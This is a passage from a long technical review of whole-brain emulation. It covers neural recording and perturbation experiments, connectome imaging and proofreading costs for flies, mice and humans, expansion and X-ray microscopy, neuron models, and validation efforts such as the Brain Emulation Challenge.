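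Researchers could learn how to make that inference from animals whose neurons they had both recorded and mapped, but such datasets are rare. In the best-known example, the MICrONS consortium filmed about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days, and then mapped the same cubic millimetre with electron microscopes. A similar approach might get around the breathing tubes in flies, because most of the fly's cell bodies lie in an outer rind that a microscope can film without looking deep into the brain. A later wiring map of the same fly would show which neuron each cell body belongs to.

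### Why watching is not enough

Even complete recordings would leave some parameters uncertain if researchers only observed the animal. A network of three neurons shows why. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and C's firing rate is the sum of their rates, each multiplied by the strength of its connection:

C = (a × A) + (b × B)

The modeller knows from the wiring map that both connections exist and wants to find a and b. In the living animal, A and B respond to the same sight or sound, so they fire together. Whenever both fire at 10 spikes a second, C also fires at 10. The modeller can conclude only that a + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and the table shows three.

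| Strength from A (a) | Strength from B (b) | C when A and B both fire at 10 | C when B is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 | –0.5 | 10 | 15 |

In the last row B inhibits C, so the three models differ even on whether B excites or inhibits C. Recording for longer does not help while A and B keep firing at equal rates. If their rates drift apart slightly, with A at 10.5 and B at 9.5, the models predict rates of 10, 10.3 and 11 for C, differences that noise could easily hide. If an experimenter silences B while A keeps firing at 10, the predictions become 5, 8 and 15, and a single measurement can identify the right model.

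A wrong choice may go unnoticed until the model is used to simulate a situation that the recordings did not include, such as an injury or a stimulus that excites only A. C would then fire three times as fast in the last row's model as in the first row's.

Real circuits are harder to analyze. If B also excites A, silencing B slows A as well, so the experimenter has to record A and C together. Because neurons have thresholds, the effect of two inputs arriving together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Some neurons may therefore need testing in combination, and even the worm's 300 neurons form 44,850 pairs.

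Optogenetics is the usual tool for such experiments because it acts within milliseconds, and its most precise versions can target single cells in a living brain. The light used to control the neurons can interfere with the light used to image them, so researchers have to choose indicators and light-sensitive proteins that respond to different colours. Drugs that act on engineered receptors can also change the activity of chosen cells, but their effects last for hours or days, which is too long to show how one neuron's spikes affect another's.

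### Testing every neuron in the roundworm

In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed applying this approach to the whole roundworm. As Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the plan, experimenters would systematically perturb neurons until they had worked out how every neuron's output depends on its inputs, then use the results to simulate the worm's full range of behaviour. The proposal assumes thousands of hours of experiments, but its proponents have published no detailed figures or budget.

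A worm tolerates a few hours of imaging in total, spread over several days, so recording thousands of hours would probably require about a thousand worms. Worms are cheap to breed, and laboratories already have strains in which every neuron carries both a light-sensitive switch and a calcium indicator. A separate technique uses fluorescent colours to identify almost every neuron, so researchers can compare the same cell across animals. To pool the results, researchers have to assume that the worms are alike, but up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

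Randi and colleagues have already done part of this work for the worm's head. They activated neurons one at a time, filmed the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapses with.

That result bears on a similar idea for the fly, whose 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion pairs, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, experimenters could test only the roughly 2 million pairs that share one. The worm data give some reason to doubt that assumption, although the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses and may be a poor guide to the fly.

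### Learning a model from recordings alone

The lo-fi group at the 2024 Foresight workshop proposed avoiding much of this work by training machine-learning models on recordings and behaviour until the models could imitate the animal, without reproducing individual synapses or ion channels. Rao reports that Catalin Mitelut of New York University described a version for rodents in a talk at the workshop. He planned to record their neurons and behaviour as they explored an open space, then train a model to predict both, much as a language model learns to predict text. The result would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria, since it would contain no wiring map.

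The workshop's comparison of approaches lists a lack of data as the first weakness of lo-fi emulation. Another is that no dataset is likely to cover every task and behaviour, so the model may fail in unfamiliar situations. This is serious because a model can fit every recording and still be wrong about what causes what, as the three-neuron network shows. The group plans to test its models with causal interventions, which would help. Participants also worried that companies or governments could misuse large collections of brain and behaviour data, and that it would be hard to tell whether such a model was conscious and could suffer.

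Patrick Mineault of the AI institute Mila was more hopeful about the data. He estimated that a million hours of neural recordings correspond to about a trillion tokens, the fragments of text from which language models learn, and thought the field might be close to having enough. His estimate implies about 280 tokens per second of recording, but Rao's summary does not explain what a token of brain activity would contain. An electrode array that follows 3,000 cells yields 600,000 numbers a second even at 200 samples per cell, whereas functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that take about ten seconds to rise and fall, so an hour of electrode recording is far more useful than an hour of functional MRI for modelling single neurons.

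A 2024 analysis by Mineault and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues quote, found about 100,000 hours of neural data in open archives, a tenth of the million hours in his estimate. The largest share came from electrodes in people with epilepsy. Data on single neurons in animals added up to 3.3 million neuron-hours, equivalent to recording a million neurons for just over three hours. Laboratories may hold far more data, as experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5% of what exists is public. That would put the total at two million hours or more, but the 5% figure is an informal guess, and much of the unpublished data may be hard to combine.

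Recordings from different animals are hard to combine because no two brains have exactly matching neurons. Mineault said that methods for aligning such recordings were improving. In one zebrafish test, however, training a model on two fish first did not improve its predictions for a third. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against reading much into a single attempt.

Research on the worm gives a rough idea of how much data this approach needs. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the animals' activity, with some success up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that accurate predictions two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors shrank as they added data. The estimate assumes that this trend continues over a thirtyfold increase in data. It also covers only spontaneous activity,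 without the sensory input or behaviour that a lo-fi emulation would need.

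## Mapping the wiring: imaging and proofreading

An emulation that meets the 2025 report's criteria needs a wiring map, though a model can be learned from recordings without one. Researchers have complete maps of about ten roundworms and of the brains of two adult fruit flies. In mammals they have mapped only small blocks of tissue. The MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample, also from the cortex, has a similar volume, which is roughly a millionth of the human brain.

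A project with enough electron microscopes could probably image an entire mouse brain today. Correcting the wiring map would cost far more than making the images, because software still makes too many mistakes when it traces neurons. Most attempts to speed up mapping therefore try to reduce how much proofreading people must do.

### Preparing and imaging the tissue

The thinnest axons determine how sharp the images must be, since they are far narrower than a synapse, which measures 200 to 800 nanometres across. To follow an axon, software needs several voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) across its width. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. The preprint *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a looser requirement of a few tens of nanometres. The choice matters because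 halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight.

Technicians pump the fixing chemicals through the brain as they kill the animal. They take the brain out and cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick so that later chemicals can soak through. They stain the slabs with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. Larger brains are harder to cut into smooth slabs.

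Electron microscopes image each slab in much thinner layers. A transmission microscope sends its beam through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A scanning microscope can instead image the surface of a block. A diamond knife then shaves off the top 25 to 100 nanometres, or an ion beam removes 5 to 20 nanometres, to expose the next surface. The ion beam gives the finest depth resolution, but both the knife and the ion beam destroy each layer after imaging. In array tomography, technicians cut all the sections first and lay them out on tape or silicon wafers, so they can image a section again if something goes wrong.

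The fastest scanning microscopes split their electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They image 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but sample changes and downtime reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 500 million billion voxels of 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these microscopes, running day and night at 200 million voxels a second, would need about four years to image it. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a handful of facilities own several.

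Published estimates of the size of a mouse brain image dataset vary almost tenfold, mainly because their assumptions differ. Boergens, Berning and colleagues (2017) assumed voxels of 15 nanometres and estimated 110 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). With 10-nanometre voxels, the total is about 500 petabytes at one byte per voxel and 1,000 at two. Compression can shrink image data 128-fold without harming later tracing, so storage for a mouse brain is expensive but manageable.

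### Split errors and merge errors

Software first has to align neighbouring images. Sections get lost or damaged, and a small shift between two images can make a thin axon seem to stop or to continue into a neighbouring axon. Zanichelli and colleagues call misalignment a dominant cause of later errors, although the best methods now leave as few as 0.06% of image pairs misaligned.

Neural networks then identify which voxels belong to the same cell. In a split error, the software breaks one neuron into pieces, so the synapses on a detached piece of axon can't be matched to a cell. In a merge error, it joins parts of different neurons, so one cell appears to have another's connections. A model built on the uncorrected map would lack some real pathways and contain some false ones.

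Even very rare errors add up along an axon. If each layer is 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long appears in 50,000 images. The table shows how often software would trace a whole axon correctly, assuming errors are independent.

| Chance of following the axon correctly from one image to the next | Whole 1 mm axon correct | Whole 10 mm axon correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | less than 1% | almost never |
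| 99.999% | 61% | less than 1% |
| 99.9999% | 95% | 61% |

Reconstructions of mammalian neurons are costly to correct because the axons are long, thin and heavily branched. Some run from the motor cortex to the lower spine. A false split in an axon near the cell body cuts off all the branches beyond it, along with their synapses.

Before software could do most of the tracing, people followed each branch by hand. Boergens and colleagues built an annotation tool that let trained people trace axons in mammalian cortex at about 1.5 millimetres an hour, 4 to 13 times faster than earlier tools allowed. A centimetre of axon still took nearly seven hours. Proofreaders now start from the software's tracing and look for places where it has split one neuron or merged two.

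Proofreading time per neuron depends heavily on the species. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron. UKRI, the British research funding agency, reports in *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that 287 researchers and a group of volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading the adult fly brain. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about 28 minutes for each of its 140,000 neurons, which is within Schons's range.

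Proofreading a mouse pyramidal neuron, a large excitatory cell in the cortex, takes about 40 hours, even when only the part of the axon near the cell body is included. This figure comes from a personal communication to Zanichelli and colleagues and is for one of the hardest kinds of neuron to trace. In the human cortex sample, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. That sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick, so most of the axons must have run out of it, and a complete human neuron would probably take much longer.

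Proofreaders do not try to remove every error. According to *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, it is not feasible to guarantee that an entire segmentation is correct. Teams aim for a chosen degree of completeness, often measured as the share of connections that lie on adequately reconstructed neurons. Mammalian maps remain far from complete even by that standard. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, people have fully proofread about 1,700 neurons, roughly 2% of the total. The first release of the human sample contained 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000 neurons.

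### The Wellcome estimate

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds health research, published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends doing it within 10 to 15 years and estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons reports these figures from the plan:

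- Imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years.
- The images would fill about 500 petabytes.
- Proofreading would cost $7–21 billion.
- The whole project could take up to 17 years.

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but Wellcome's estimate implies about 3,000 times as much proofreading as the fly needed. The mouse average is nearly three hours per neuron, far less than the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell, probably because most of a mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. At 40 hours per neuron, the total would be 1.4 million person-years.

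The non-profit E11 Bio (2024) adapted Wellcome's figures and concluded that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. But its breakdown adds $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation, which puts proofreading's share between 86% and 95%. E11 Bio develops a technology for avoiding manual proofreading, so it has an interest in a high figure, but proofreading is most of the cost at either end of the range.

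The human cortex project shows signs of the same imbalance. According to Rao, Daniel Berger of Harvard told the 2024 Foresight workshop that the team obtained the sample in 2014 and imaged it within a year. Their preprint appeared in 2021, so imaging took only a small part of those seven years, though reconstruction was probably not the only cause of the delay.

### Cost per neuron

The 2025 report tracks progress by cost per neuron, which covers preparing, imaging, tracing and proofreading the tissue. It estimates that the first roundworm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. The report's website, also by Zanichelli and colleagues, extends the trend to about $1 by 2030. It sets the budget at which a map becomes realistic at $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

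| Brain | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, at the recent zebrafish cost | 70 million | $100 | $7 billion |
| Mouse, on a $1 billion budget | 70 million | about $14 | $1 billion |
| Human, at the recent zebrafish cost | 86 billion | $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Human, on a $100 billion budget | 86 billion | about $1.20 | $100 billion |

A mouse map therefore has to be about seven times cheaper per neuron than the zebrafish work, and a human map more than eighty times cheaper. Schons also considers a $1 billion human map, which would cost about one cent per neuron.

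The zebrafish figure understates the work remaining, because neurons in larger brains cost more to image and proofread. Imaging costs depend on tissue volume, and a larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometres of brain per neuron, compared with about 7,000 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human. Longer branches also take longer to proofread. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, ten times the full cost of a neuron in a small animal. Proofreading a pyramidal neuron's local axon costs about $400 in direct labour, assuming proofreaders earn $10 an hour, or $500 to $1,000 when a laboratory buys the work as a service.

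The long fall from $16,500 is also hard to extrapolate because it is based on only a few projects, on animals with very different neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody can draw a precise trend line for reconstruction methods, because teams differed in computing power, image quality and their definition of a finished neuron.

### Automated proofreading

Software that detects and repairs errors is the most direct remedy. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) presents a tool that works on the three-dimensional shapes of neurons. According to the paper, modern segmentation is exceptionally accurate, but large maps still need correction afterwards. Better images and tracing methods also help. In a newer sample of mouse hippocampus, proofreading one kind of axon took a fifth of the usual time. If the gain carries over to the cortex,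 this suggests a cost of about $80 per neuron there.

PATHFINDER, which Google researchers and colleagues released in 2025, could save much more proofreading work. It first divides the images into fragments that are unlikely to merge different neurons, and proposes many ways of joining them. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, uses a wider area of the images to score whether each proposed shape resembles a real neuron. The system then rejects implausible branches and joins that a person would otherwise have to find.

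The developers tested PATHFINDER on the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier methods. From this they calculated that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. The figure is a projection from a small volume with high-quality images. Zanichelli and colleagues say such a speedup would transform the economics of mapping "if validated and generalized across different datasets".

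The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which implies that the older speed in the comparison was about 800. At the older speed, a mouse brain would take about 310,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's estimate of 100,000. At PATHFINDER's speed it would take about 3,700, a saving of about 27-fold on Wellcome's estimate.

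That would still change the budget. Wellcome's figures imply a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so 3,700 person-years would cost $260 million to $780 million. Paying proofreaders $10 an hour would reduce the bill to about $75 million, roughly the cost of imaging.

Automation may also improve with use, because every correction a person makes becomes training data for the next version of the software. Errors caused by missing sections are harder to remove this way, because the images do not contain the lost stretch of axon.

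### Mouse mapping in 2026

Nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain when the final edition of the 2025 report came out in January 2026. The next projects aim for volumes of about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health launched the largest programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023. Schons writes that the programme plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Google Research is also working on a small part of the mouse brain and compares the project to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists refined their methods on a small portion of the genome before sequencing the rest.

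Proofreading is also slowing work on much smaller brains. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. In his 2026 essay, Schons calls proofreading the most laborious part of the project. It was still under way when he wrote, and the team expected to finish the map that year.

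### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper and more common than electron microscopes, but they cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a thin slice in the ingredients of a gel, which anchors the cells' molecules as it sets. They then loosen the proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly in all directions. Repeating the process with further gels can expand the tissue 24-fold, so an ordinary microscope can resolve features originally about 15 nanometres across. One such protocol takes four to five days.

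In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used their expansion method, LICONN, to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex and hippocampus. They resolved detail of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. They used the same tracing software as electron microscopy teams, proofread the results by hand, and reached comparable accuracy. They also labelled particular proteins to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones.

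LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, compared with about 6 for a 91-beam electron microscope at its higher average speed, so a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years instead of 80. Since the team used a standard, fairly inexpensive microscope, faster optics could close the gap. Expanding whole brains without distorting them will be harder, because neighbouring slices have to fit together again after swelling.

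### Protein barcodes

Expansion also lets researchers label neurons so that software no longer has to follow every axon without a break. They use viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins, and each neuron produces a random combination of these proteins, which antibodies reveal and which acts as a barcode. If a section is missing, software can match the pieces on either side by their barcodes. E11 Bio calls its version, PRISM, "self-proofreading".

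Research groups have shown in small samples that software can match separated fragments of neurons in this way. Whole brains will need many more barcodes. In 2007 an early method called Brainbow produced about 100 distinguishable colours, whereas 25 markers that are each present or absent would give about 33 million barcodes. In a human brain, about 2,400 neurons would share each barcode, but most of them would be far enough apart to distinguish by position. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million human neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

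Getting the barcodes into the neurons is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood, and the method doesn't work on neurons without a barcode. The proteins also have to spread evenly within each cell, or the tip of a long axon may show a different code from the cell body. Before relying on barcodes, researchers need to compare a barcoded sample with an electron microscope map of similar tissue to see how many neurons and synapses the labels miss. Delivery would be even harder in people, because researchers would have to introduce the genes while the person was alive.

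### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so technicians can cut far fewer sections and lose less material between them. Researchers have used X-rays to resolve single synapses in small samples, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres. This imaging requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-ray beams, and these facilities receive far more requests than they can serve. The strong radiation also damages the tissue.

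The largest X-ray project, an Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE, plans to image a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. The map would show where cells lie and where their longer branches run, but not individual synapses.

Logan Collins proposes closing this gap by expanding the tissue before X-raying it. At the 2024 workshop, he said the method could image the entire human connectome within about a year. The workshop's comparison table lists the cost of a custom-built beamline as $10–20 million. Rao reports Collins's claim but not the imaging speed it is based on. Collins was starting with small tissue samples, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe combining expansion with X-ray imaging as a theoretical proposal.

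Collins's method would have to be much faster than SYNAPSE's. To show 20-nanometre detail at a resolution of 300 nanometres, the tissue would have to swell 15-fold in each direction, which increases its volume about 3,400 times. A human brain would then occupy about four cubic metres. At the 0.2 cubic millimetres a second that SYNAPSE hopes to reach in its next phase, imaging the enlarged brain would take more than 600 years, or about 80 years if 40-nanometre detail were enough. Collins may have a faster design in mind, but no experiment has yet come close to the speed he needs.

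### Why imaging becomes the limit

A human brain is far too large for manual proofreading. At the human cortex sample's rate of 3.5 hours per neuron, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. Even if PATHFINDER cut this 84-fold, the work would still take 1.8 million person-years. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on software that needs almost no human help.

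Once such software exists, anyone can run it on as many computers as they can pay for. Imaging is harder to speed up because every piece of tissue has to pass through a physical instrument. The LessWrong essay on emulation and the AI transition estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. It multiplies the 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain by 2,400, the ratio of the brains' volumes. The essay describes the mouse scan as already done, but the 80 microscope-years come from Zanichelli and colleagues' calculation of what twenty microscopes could do.

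The estimate is sound if the voxels measure 10 nanometres and microscopes do not get faster. Finishing in five years would take 38,000 microscopes, costing $19 billion at the lowest price Zanichelli and colleagues give and $380 billion at the highest. Voxels of 20 nanometres would reduce the imaging time eightfold, to about 24,000 microscope-years. But the thinnest axons would then be only two or three voxels wide, which would make tracing errors more likely, so extra proofreading might take up some of the time saved.

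Imaging also sets a minimum cost per neuron. Wellcome estimates that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. If the cost grew in proportion to brain volume, imaging a human brain would cost $480–720 billion, or about $6 to $8 per neuron. A $100 billion budget allows $1.20 per neuron, so imaging would have to become five to seven times cheaper even if tracing and proofreading cost nothing.

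Expansion microscopy might achieve this, but not at its present speed. Imaging a human brain with LICONN's microscope would take about 900,000 microscope-years. According to the LessWrong essay, existing light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, collect voxels 56 times faster. They would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years if they matched LICONN's resolution, but they do not yet. Hundreds of technicians or robots would also have to cut, swell, stain and mount the tissue without losing sections.

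Experts disagree about whether anyone could handle the data. Google Research wrote that a map of a human brain could require up to a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), which was beyond existing technology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate more data, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at two bytes per voxel, but are more optimistic because 128-fold compression would reduce it to about 20 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). If the scan took a year, the compressed images would arrive at about 5 terabits a second, well below the 400 terabits a second that remain after filtering in experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The computers would have to be close to the microscopes and compress the images as they came in.

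## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

A connectome alone is not a working model. A modeller also has to know how strongly each synapse acts on the next cell, how long the effect lasts, and how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. A map of a dead brain also gives no rules for how these properties change with experience. Working all this out from the structure and molecules of the neurons is called the translation problem. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter, describes it as the last and hardest step towards brain emulation.

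Software can infer from electron microscope images which neurotransmitter a fly neuron releases, and so whether its synapses probably excite or inhibit other cells. To estimate the strength of a connection, modellers often count its synapses. If neuron A makes ten synapses on neuron C and neuron B makes five, they give A's connection twice the weight. Cook and colleagues refined this for the roundworm by counting how many consecutive sections each synapse spans. Both rules assume that equal amounts of contact have equal effects. This is hard to check from the map because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, electron microscopes reveal almost nothing about the receptors and ion channels that set a synapse's strength and a neuron's excitability.

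### Simple and detailed neuron models

How much is missing depends on the neuron model. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has a single equation:

τ × dV/dt = (E − V) + R × I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and dV/dt is its rate of change. I is the current arriving from other neurons, and R, the membrane's resistance, converts that current into a voltage. The term E − V pulls the voltage back towards its resting value E, and the time constant τ sets how fast this happens. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike, resets the voltage and sends a pulse of current to the neurons downstream.

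A small calculation shows why connection strengths matter. In this example, a neuron rests at −60 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Its true input is steady and would raise the voltage by 15 millivolts if the neuron never fired. The table shows what happens when a modeller underestimates the strength of that input. The calculation ignores the short pause after each spike.

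| Modelled input | R × I | Time to reach threshold | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 mV | 22 ms | 46 |
| 10% too weak | 13.5 mV | 27 ms | 37 |
| 30% too weak | 10.5 mV | 61 ms | 16 |
| 40% too weak | 9 mV | never | 0 |

An error of 10% reduces the neuron's spikes by about a fifth, and an error of 40% stops it from firing. Every neuron downstream then receives the wrong input.

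Hodgkin-Huxley models, named after the two physiologists who worked out how a squid's nerve fibre fires, replace the threshold with the ion channels that produce the spike. In its original form the equation is:

C × dV/dt = −gNa × m³h × (V − ENa) − gK × n⁴ × (V − EK) − gL × (V − EL) + I

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The next three terms are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation that depends on the voltage. The model produces spikes without a separate rule for when to fire, because the sodium channels open quickly and the potassium channels open a little later.

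A multi-compartment model divides the cell into short segments and solves such equations for each one. Neighbouring segments exchange current in proportion to the difference between their voltages, so a signal arriving at the tip of a branch fades or grows on its way to the cell body. Modellers have to supply far more information for this than for an integrate-and-fire neuron:

| | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley |
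|---|---|---|
| Cell shape | none | every branch, in short segments |
| Properties of the cell | resting voltage, threshold, reset voltage, time constant, resistance | amount of each type of ion channel, possibly segment by segment, and how fast its gates open and close |
| Properties of each synapse | strength, sign, delay | position on the cell, receptor type, strength, rise and decay |

The wiring map supplies the neurons' shapes and the positions of their synapses, but most of the rest has to come from other experiments. BAAIWorm, a roundworm model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, shows how few such experiments exist. It represents 136 neurons, in segments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Even if each channel type were spread evenly over a cell, the model would need 1,904 channel densities, one for each type in each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues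 report that the modellers checked five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings and derived the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

Adding detail can therefore make a model less certain. If each of 14 channel densities could take ten values, a single cell would have 100 trillion possible settings, and many of them might reproduce the same few recordings. An integrate-and-fire model has fewer parameters to get wrong, but it cannot represent what happens inside the cell's branches.

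### Testing translation on artificial tissue

At the 2023 Foresight workshop, Randal Koene of Carboncopies argued that collecting more data would not be enough and that researchers should prioritize system identification, an engineering term for working out a system's rules from measurements of it. The Foresight Institute's summary of his talk lists obstacles including errors that accumulate from step to step and an explosion in the number of possible parameter settings. He recommended metrics, validation data and repeated rounds of testing, starting with simulated tissue.

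The case for starting there is that nobody knows the right answer for a real brain. When a model of real tissue fails, the scan may have missed synapses, the software may have merged two axons, or the equations may be too simple, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone. A wrong model can also fit the recordings, as the three-neuron network showed. Researchers who build the tissue themselves know every connection and its strength, so they can trace a mistake to the step that caused it.

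Koene presented a platform for such tests at the 2024 workshop. In its newsletter that summer, the Carboncopies Foundation (2024) introduced the Brain Emulation Challenge, a contest based on the platform. The foundation is also writing an ethics framework that covers informed consent and fair access for patients, and its *Events* page lists a panel on the neuroethics of brain emulation on 30 June 2024.

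The foundation held an online workshop on the Challenge in February 2025. Konrad Kording, a computational neuroscientist, explained that inferring function from data is an inverse problem, in which researchers must reason back from effects to causes, and that it gets harder as the system grows. He argued that solving it may require measuring the molecules in neurons directly. Razvan Marinescu described simulators of MRI scanners that could help calibrate large brain models against scans of living people. Philip Shiu and Janne Lappalainen presented their models of the fly.

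The Carboncopies Foundation reported in its newsletter that participants in the workshop's closing discussion broadly agreed that the main obstacle was the lack of rigorous validation, and no longer a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues also list the lack of standard tests among the field's main problems, but they consider the shortage of data more fundamental. Their view is better supported. A fair test of a model of a real brain needs recordings that the modellers did not use, and the foundation acknowledges that high-resolution recordings of living brains remain difficult to collect. The workshop's conclusion fits the fly better, because the fly's wiring has been mapped and people can already build rival models from the map.

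### How the Challenge works

The organisers first use a program called Netmorph to grow artificial tissue. It simulates neurons growing realistic axons and dendrites (the branches that receive most inputs) and marks the places where they come close enough to form synapses. A second program, part of the foundation's BrainGenix platform, selects some of these sites, assigns neuron and synapse models, and trains the circuit with learning rules until it performs a particular function, which the organisers keep secret.

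The organisers then run virtual experiments on the tissue. The software produces simulated electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, to which the organisers can add the kinds of noise and faults that real instruments produce. Entrants try to build a working model from these data.

An entry's main score depends on whether its model performs the hidden function. Secondary scores compare the model's activity and wiring with the original's. The organisers plan several tiers of difficulty, each with larger and more realistic tissue than the last, so that people can see where a method starts to fail.

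Artificial tissue contains only the mechanisms its makers thought to include, so a method could score perfectly on it and still fail on a mouse. This could happen if signals outside synapses turn out to matter in real brains and the software leaves them out. The Carboncopies Foundation accepts that success on synthetic data does not guarantee success on biological data. Failure is stronger evidence, because a method that cannot recover a circuit of a few hundred simple neurons from clean data has little chance with real tissue.

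Progress since the workshop has been slow. In its announcement, *Brain Emulation Challenge Workshop*, the Carboncopies Foundation promised a two-part series leading to hands-on experience, but the February 2025 session is still the latest workshop on the foundation's home page. The team showed a poster on the Challenge at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025 and wrote a month later that the launch was approaching. That year Thomas Liao, who leads the foundation's software work, completed a thesis on a faster version of the system that generates the data. In March 2026 the foundation still described the Challenge as under development.

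BrainGenix hosts a public code repository for the Challenge, with a training set in several tiers, and the Carboncopies Foundation's website has a "Take the Challenge" link. No entries or scores seem to have appeared. The foundation's home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, has an undated graphic that lists launching the platform as a goal for the coming year.

### Shiu's model of the whole fly brain

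The two fly models, both published in *Nature* in 2024, fill the gaps in the wiring map in opposite ways. Shiu and colleagues modeled the entire brain using the simplest neuron model available, the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The Carboncopies Foundation says their model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Whether a neuron's synapses excite or inhibit depends on its neurotransmitter, which software inferred.

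The team activated the model's sensory neurons for taste or touch, let the activity spread through the network, and noted which neurons fired further along. From this they predicted which cells drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed the predictions. This is strong evidence for the model because the team had not trained it to behave like a fly.

It is also evidence about a particular kind of behaviour, responses that run along fairly direct routes from sensory neurons to motor neurons. For example, a fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with, and a fly with dust on its antennae brushes them. Crude rules for synaptic strength are most likely to work on such routes. The model's response to sugar is the same whether the fly is hungry or full, although a real fly's response depends on when it last ate. The model also has no hormones, and its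 wiring does not change with experience.

### Lappalainen's trained network

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled only the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 64 cell types and more than 45,000 neurons. They took the connections from the wiring map and left the unknown properties of neurons and synapses as free parameters. They then adjusted these parameters, without using any recordings of neural activity, until the network could detect motion in clips of natural video.

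The trained network behaved much like the fly's. One set of cells responded to increases in light and another to decreases, and T4 and T5 cells each responded to movement in a particular direction. The Carboncopies Foundation reports that the model's predictions matched data from more than 25 experimental studies. The model also suggested roles for several other cell types, including some in motion pathways that nobody has yet tested.

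The method works because the modellers knew what the circuit was for, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's plan did not require anyone to understand a circuit's purpose. Much of a fly's brain, and most of a mouse's, has no task that a modeller could specify and train a model to do. Training on a wrongly guessed task could also push the parameters towards values that solve that task in a way the animal does not.

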